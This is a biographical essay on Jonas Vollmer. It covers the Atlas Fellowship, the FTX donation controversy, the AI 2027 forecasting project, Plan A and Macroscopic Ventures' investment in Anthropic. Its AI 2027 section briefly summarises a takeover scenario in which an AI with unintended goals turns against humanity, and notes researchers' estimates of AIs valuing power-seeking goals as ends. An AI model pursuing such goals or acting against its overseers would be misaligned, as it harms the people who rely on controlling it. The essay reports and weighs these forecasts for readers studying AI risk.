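Vollmer next founded the Atlas Fellowship with Ashley Lin and Sydney von Arx to find talented people before they had a project to fund. The founders thought many of the world's problems lacked talented people to work on them, while much of the world's talent was stuck in high school trying to impress university admissions officers. They thought money and the company of similar peers might free some of these students to start important work earlier. In *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*, they offered about 100 students a $50,000 scholarship each and a free summer programme. Applicants had to be in high school or aged 14 to 19.

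Open Philanthropy gave the Atlas Fellowship $5 million. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, gave another $5 million, according to the EA Forum's entry on the fellowship. Scholarships alone would take up half of the $10 million. In 2022, Atlas ran five 11-day programmes for 111 fellows from 18 countries. The fellows rated the programme 9 out of 10, both right afterwards and several months later. By then, the typical fellow also reported using techniques for clearer thinking about once a week, up from once a month. These results are encouraging, but the fellows had chosen to come and had received a great deal of money, and there was no comparison group.

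In February 2023 a forum user asked why 100 high schoolers needed $50,000 each. The user estimated the full cost at $80,000 to $90,000 per fellow and noted that two older summer programmes, SPARC and ESPR, attracted excellent students without such scholarships. Defenders replied that a large prize surely attracts some extra talent, and that students can use the money to develop their abilities. Whether the scholarships were worthwhile depends on how many fellows would have come for the summer programme alone. Giving those fellows $50,000 was useful only if they spent it on something that mattered.

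When Atlas opened applications for its second year that April, it had cut the scholarship to $10,000. Fellows would again attend an 11-day programme, this time with a focus on AI. Applicants answered questions such as whether aliens would be more likely to enjoy the taste of human food or the sound of human music. Up to 100 finalists who did not get a place would receive $1,000 each.

Atlas and its main funder described the fellowship's purpose differently. Atlas told applicants that it selected for intelligence, rationality and agency rather than shared values, and that it was not trying to change their career plans. Open Philanthropy filed its $5 million grant under efforts to enlarge the community working on global catastrophic risks, and repeated that aim when it gave another $1.8 million. The two descriptions are compatible if bright teenagers who learn about AI risk tend to choose to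 work on it without being pushed. At least one fellow, from Singapore, credited Atlas's sessions on AGI with inspiring him to help write a proposal for an international AI verification agency. Still, applicants in the second year were as young as 13, and their families had good reason to want to know the funder's aim.

Vollmer announced the programme's closure in the Atlas Fellowship's *November 2023 Update* (2023), a letter signed "Jonas", and gave three reasons. He had hoped to reach hundreds of students a year, but funders were now unlikely to pay for that. With a frankness unusual in a farewell letter, he wrote that the programme had helped exceptional young people pursue ambitious projects, but "to a lesser degree than I initially hoped". He and other staff also expected to do more good by working on AI safety, given how fast AI was advancing. This last reason makes sense even if the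 programme was a success, because a talented 15-year-old needs years to become useful and Vollmer had come to think that AI was advancing too fast for that.

### FTX and the boards of EA charities

Vollmer thought that effective altruists argued too much about spending on the scale of Atlas. In *EA Forum discourse tracks actual stakes very poorly*, he estimated that loose spending norms accounted for $1 million to $30 million of the movement's expenses in 2022. He put the cost of failing to protect or increase its assets, for example by not hedging against a fall in cryptocurrencies, at $1 billion to $30 billion. He has a point about scale, but the comparison is a little unfair to the forum's readers, because they could hope to influence what EA organisations spent, while the large losses came mostly from the private fortunes of a few donors.

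Bankman-Fried's fortune disappeared in November 2022, when his exchange, FTX, collapsed and its misuse of customers' money came to light. On 15 March 2023 TIME reported that several EA leaders had heard warnings years earlier that Bankman-Fried was dishonest and ran his trading firm recklessly. In the forum discussion of that report, Vollmer wrote that the bankruptcy had been hard to foresee "despite warning flags" and that accepting the money had been "the right judgment call ex ante", meaning given what people knew at the time. He was also defending his own decision, since Atlas had taken $5 million from the FTX Future Fund.

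TIME's reporting partly supports him. None of the early employees who had warned about Bankman-Fried said they had expected fraud on this scale. But one of them, Naia Bouscal, denied that these had been normal start-up quarrels. She pointed out that the first warnings came before Bankman-Fried was one of the world's richest people, and that he might never have become so rich if EA leaders had listened.

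Vollmer asked what probability of fraud should lead a charity to refuse a donation. He put the base rate of fraud among companies at 1 to 2 percent, and considered stealing from unsuspecting customers much worse than deceiving professional investors, who know the risks. He said he was "genuinely confused" about where to draw the line. Another commenter replied that a charity can rely on investors' acceptance of a risk only if it knows no more than they do, and that the base rate no longer applies if the charity has heard private warnings. The commenter added that someone willing to cheat investors could not be trusted with customers' deposits either, particularly at a company as lightly regulated as FTX.

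This is the better argument, at least for people who had received the warnings. Vollmer's position is much easier to defend for a recipient who had heard nothing. One can also accept taking the money, as some commenters did, but object to holding Bankman-Fried up as a role model.

The same discussion also covered whether EA charities need more lawyers and accountants on their boards. One commenter proposed nine members, six chosen mainly for commitment to the mission and three for professional skills. Vollmer, who prefers boards of three to six, answered that three people who deeply understand the mission would choose better successors than nine who are less committed. His critics thought that professional expertise might have spared Effective Ventures, the parent charity of CEA and EA Funds, some of its trouble with the British charity regulator. They also noted that a three-person board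 may be unable to make valid decisions once someone steps aside over a conflict of interest, which would happen regularly in a movement where funders, managers and grantees often know each other.

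## AI 2027, Macroscopic Ventures and his views on AI strategy

After Atlas closed, Vollmer worked at the AI Futures Project, where he helped warn the public about what AI companies might soon build. He also helped manage Macroscopic Ventures, a charity that Anthropic (2021), now one of the leading AI developers, had named among its first investors.

### The scenario

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed story about the next few years. As Scott Alexander summarizes it in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028. China steals the leading American model, both countries cut corners on safety to stay ahead, and machines do most of the economy's work by about 2029. The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, an AI with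 goals its makers did not intend turns against humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, people keep control, but fewer than a hundred tech bosses and American officials hold the power. Vollmer gave feedback on the text but did not write it.

The AI 2027 team itself mostly expected slower progress than its scenario describes. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the explosion in AI capabilities moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was still writing. Other members, including Alexander, had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the text as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, which implies about a one-in-five chance of progress at least that fast.

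### The 2025 funding proposal

The fullest statement of strategy under Vollmer's name is *AI forecasting and policy research by the AI 2027 team*, a spring 2025 Manifund post in which he asked donors to support the project through the end of 2026. He posted it from his own account but wrote "we" throughout, so it gives the team's position and perhaps not his own order of priorities.

According to the proposal, many people in influential positions were barely paying attention to AGI, while hundreds of others were already trying to make it go well through technical research, government work or legislation such as SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. But the second group kept making foreseeable mistakes because they lacked a detailed picture of how AGI might arrive. They underestimated internal deployment, meaning an AI company's own use of its models, and gave too little weight to the US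 executive branch.

AI 2027's concern about these two mistakes is understandable. If a company uses its best AI to speed up its own research, rules that apply only when a product goes on sale come too late. And if the crucial period lasts a few months, Congress may not pass a law in time, whereas a president can act within days.

The team's remedy was "full-stack futurism", meaning forecasts that go beyond chips and benchmark scores to cover what AI does in the world, whether it follows human intentions and how governments respond. The team would add policy recommendations, for example on transparency at AI companies, and take the forecasts and recommendations to people with power.

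It often did so through tabletop exercises. Eight to fourteen people spend about four hours playing the US president, China, the head of the leading AI company and other actors, and try to do what those actors would really do. According to the AI Futures Project, the game begins in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. The team chose this moment because it considered later events much harder to predict. Most games end with superintelligence. Cyberattacks always occur, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games escalate to a world war. Past players include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists.

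An exercise like this can make an official notice a decision they have never thought about. Nobody can use it to estimate how likely a war over Taiwan is, because the players start from the team's own scenario and may act out its assumptions.

As evidence of success, Vollmer reported about a million visitors to the scenario's website and about 35 exercises, though elsewhere in the same proposal he said about 30. Demand for the exercises had spread only by word of mouth, and two people had told the team that playing led them to change their career path. At 8 to 14 players each, 35 exercises have room for 280 to 490 people, so two is not many, although others may have changed course without telling the team. The number of visitors is more impressive, and it is relevant if the problem is that people aren't paying attention, but it doesn't show that anyone made a better decision.

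The team wanted to raise between $1.9 million and $4.7 million, depending on how many researchers it hired, up to a maximum of five. By September 2025 it had received $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, and $3.05 million from private donors, according to an update on Manifund's *AI Futures Project* page. The total, $4.49 million, was close to the top of the range. The fund also promised to match the next $500,000 in donations.

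Vollmer told donors that they were betting on a team and a broad type of work, and he gave odds for specific activities instead of promising them. The exercises, the blog, meetings with policymakers and journalists, and a new ending with a "playbook" for the US executive branch each had a 50–75 percent chance of becoming a priority in the second half of 2025. Better forecasts and other new endings had a 25–50 percent chance. As at Atlas, the plan was to find able people first and let them work out what to do. This is reasonable in a field that changes every few months, but it makes it hard for a donor to say later that the project failed.

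Two donors who gave $5,000 each had reservations. Austin Chen, who approved the proposal for Manifund, thought the team already had plenty of researchers and might gain more from hiring someone who could produce content for a wide audience. So far it had relied on outsiders such as Alexander for that. Chen also believed the exercises were costly because each needed an expert facilitator in the room, and he suggested an online version or a board game. Vollmer replied that the team might develop both, but he did not respond to the point about hiring.

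Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who distributes money through Manifund, found the scenario "scarily plausible", though substantially faster than he expected. He said he would be much more optimistic about the team's influence on policy if it hired someone with substantial policy or lobbying experience. This second reservation is more serious, because the proposal criticised others for misjudging government. Thomas Larsen, a member of the team, had founded an advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy, and the team consulted outside advisers before its most important decisions, but none of the five staff members listed a job in the executive branch.

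### How the diagnosis has held up

The two mistakes that Vollmer's proposal picked out look like the right ones to focus on in late 2026. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders know about this effect of internal deployment only because Anthropic gave an evaluator access to its data, and they still can't check most of the case for it.

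The executive branch has mattered too, and anyone who had prepared only for legislation would have missed two of its actions. In 2026 the US government issued an export control directive to suspend all access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 29 September President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments.

The complaint that influential people barely pay attention now seems less accurate, at least for Washington. In the scenario, the US government starts paying attention only in early 2027. But officials can pay attention without understanding the problem, and voluntary commitments are much weaker than the close control over AI companies that the scenario describes. The AI Futures Project may deserve some credit for the attention, since Vice President Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Rodriguez and Cox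 (2026). It is unclear whether the scenario changed any decision by him or others in government. Events in 2026 have therefore supported the team's view of the problem more than its case for the remedy, which nobody has really tested.

### Criticism, later forecasts and Plan A

Nanda's doubt about the speed of the scenario is closely tied to its title, which many people will read as a prediction. Alexander explained that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Vollmer proposed an additional ending with longer timelines, to make clear that the team was not confident in AGI by 2027 or soon after.

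A related problem is that detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to be true. If a story has ten independent steps and each is 80 percent likely, there is an 11 percent chance that all ten happen. The authors know this. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland discussed the scenario's account of the AIs' goals, in which they come to value things that are useful for almost any goal as ends in themselves. He recalled giving this perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance, and said that any specific guess about an AI's goals would be unlikely.

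The EAF guidelines that Vollmer signed in 2019 warned of a similar effect from graphic descriptions of suffering. *AI 2027* covers a different subject and helpfully gives its forecasts in appendices, but far more people will remember the story than the appendices. A vivid scenario is still a good way to get officials to think through a problem, though it gives them a poor sense of how probable the problem is.

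Julia Schneider, in a German comic essay, objected to the choice of endings in *AI 2027*. She asked whether the only options were really rule by American and Chinese tech oligarchs or subjugation by a superintelligence, though she admitted she was exaggerating a little. By her account almost every German outlet covered the scenario, from *Der Spiegel* to a Protestant Sunday paper, so many readers saw only these two futures. The AI Futures Project had invited alternatives from the start, offering $2,500 for a high-quality rival scenario. It also offered $100 for finding an error and at least $250 for changing the team's mind on an important forecast.

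By July 2026 the team had also published a more hopeful scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. It resembles the new ending that Vollmer had told donors about, in which the US government responds wisely to AGI. Lawfare introduced it as an example of "scenario scrutiny", testing a policy by writing out in detail how it might work.

In Plan A, the US and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and to verify that both comply, which delays superintelligence until 2040. Research continues at a steadier pace, and companies publish how they train their models but keep customers' conversations private. Other companies and countries can then catch up, so no small group controls the best AI. Plan A suggests that verification is feasible because about 99 percent of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that governments could declare to each other.

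The weak point is that if the deal collapses, a new race could go much faster than the one the deal stopped, because the world will keep building chips during the slowdown. To prevent this, Kokotajlo proposes destroying the data centres built since the agreement. Two governments would then have to give up very valuable assets just when they have stopped trusting each other.

The authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at only 5 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo added that even then there would be a roughly 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. Together, these estimates imply a chance of about 4 to 17 percent that the world adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe. Kokotajlo supports the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

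In September 2025, Kokotajlo argued that AGI could arrive by 2029, according to *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*. In July 2026, his median date for full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, as Rodriguez and Cox report. The milestones differ slightly, but his estimate seems to have ended up within a year of the one he held at the launch.

Vollmer does not appear to have published a timeline of his own. He may be among the "other members of the team" whose medians Alexander gave, and the proposal he posted includes a warning that AGI "might come within a few years". It is unclear whether he worked on Plan A, since his name disappeared from the team page at some point in 2026. His reasoning when he closed Atlas in 2023 is better evidence of his personal view, but it doesn't include a date either.

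### Macroscopic Ventures

Vollmer's connection to Macroscopic Ventures predates the AI Futures Project. In 2021, when Macroscopic was still called the Center for Emerging Risk Research, he sat on its four-person board with Ruairí Donnelly, David Althaus and Daniel Kestenholz, according to its *Transparency* page. Althaus and Stefan Torges had co-written the EAF guidelines with him. Torges later became managing director and oversaw more than $20 million in AI safety grants, according to Forethought's *Stefan Torges* page. Several of the people who had turned EAF towards s-risks ended up at a much richer organisation. Macroscopic had taken its present name by March 2025, when editors were using it in the EA Forum's *Anthropic* entry.

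Macroscopic's priorities closely resemble EAF's later interests. According to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* entry, the first is conflict, which it tries to reduce through work on cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can avoid harmful conflict and reach agreements. EAF had put conflict at the centre of its plan for 2020. The second is the misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people, a subject that Althaus and Tobias Baumann wrote about in April 2020. Macroscopic hopes to prevent such misuse through measures such as controls on computing power or better security against theft. The third is the welfare of AI systems, the digital minds that s-risk researchers worry about.

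However, the entry describes the first two as ways of reducing existential risks and does not mention s-risks. This may be a volunteer editor's wording, but it would also fit the 2019 guidelines, which favoured writing about practical measures. In its own Idealist profile, *Macroscopic Ventures*, the organisation also lists animal welfare and says it wants a future "guided by reason and compassion".

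The largest grant with a known figure is a $15 million commitment in May 2021 to the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on how advanced AI can cooperate. According to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* entry, $3 million went to Carnegie Mellon University in September 2021 for a laboratory led by Vincent Conitzer on the same subject. Besides CLR, Macroscopic has funded a New York University programme on the ethics of nonhuman minds and the Institute for Law and AI. It gave away about $30 million in 2025. In the undated Idealist profile, it reports a team of 14 and up to $100 million a year for grants and investments combined.

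Its assets have been volatile. According to successive versions of its EA Forum entry, they were worth about $45 million in late 2020, $350 million in late May 2021 and $550 million that September, mostly in forms that were hard to sell. By July 2022 they had fallen by almost two thirds, to about $200 million. The $15 million commitment would have been a third of its assets in late 2020 but about 4 percent in May 2021.

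### The Anthropic shares

Macroscopic invested in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, and in its second, which raised $580 million and was led by Sam Bankman-Fried. Vollmer was on Macroscopic's board in 2021, but it is unclear who decided to invest. When *AI 2027* came out, Anthropic was worth $60 billion, and Alexander presented the investment as a "more practical form of successful AI forecasting". Anthropic went public in November 2026, and the Associated Press put its value after the first day of trading at roughly $1.75 trillion. It is unclear how much Macroscopic invested or whether it has kept its shares, and neither can be worked out from its total assets, which include everything else it owned.

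The best argument for such an investment is that, if it were very successful, its profits could fund research on AI conflict or AI welfare for decades, and few donors support that research. Shares in an AI company are also a kind of hedge, since they tend to gain value if AI advances quickly, which is when safety work is most urgent. Such an investment fits Vollmer's complaint that effective altruists had done too little to protect and increase their assets, although he was not defending the purchase of Anthropic shares when he made it.

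But the money also helped build a leading company in a technology that the investor considers dangerous. In 2021 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was thrilled to have investors who supported its mission and expected to concentrate on research in the near term. Five years later Anthropic sells some of the most capable models in the world, and METR's assessment suggests that those models are speeding up the company's own research, which is the process *AI 2027* warns about.

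An investor can answer that someone else would have supplied the money. That is often true of a popular company, but perhaps less true of a new one raising its first $124 million. If others would have replaced Macroscopic's money, though, then Macroscopic probably had little influence over Anthropic and can't also claim to have made the company safer. The case for investing then rests on the profits and how well Macroscopic spends them.

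The stock listing makes it easier to treat buying the shares and keeping them as separate decisions. Private shares are hard to sell, while listed ones have a market price and, once any initial restrictions end, plenty of buyers. Selling would not take money from Anthropic, because the buyer pays the previous owner, so it can't undo any harm the original investment did. It would protect a charity's budget from a fall in one company's share price, a danger that the collapse of FTX gives charities reason to take seriously. It would also remove a conflict of interest.

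Vollmer's two jobs can create such a conflict, because he helped run a group that makes policy recommendations about AI companies while he helped manage an investor in one of them. The group disclosed on its website his role at Macroscopic, which it described as an AI venture fund, and Alexander mentioned the Anthropic investment as a credential at the launch. There is no sign that the investment softened the group's message. Plan A would slow down every leading AI company, including Anthropic, and force them all to publish their research. It is much harder to tell whether an investment has influenced a funder's grants, because outsiders rarely learn which critics of a company the funder decided not to support.

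Anthropic now plans to give away far more than Macroscopic can. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes a plan to commit 5 percent of the company's shares to a new fund if stockholders approve. The board could add 2 percent for every 50 percent increase in the company's value above a set baseline. If Anthropic is worth $1.75 trillion, 5 percent is about $88 billion, or nearly 3,000 times what Macroscopic gave in 2025. But Anthropic will own the fund outright, so the fund probably won't pay for work that Anthropic would rather not see. Macroscopic can still usefully fund such work, and it would be easier to trust Macroscopic to do so if it held no Anthropic shares.
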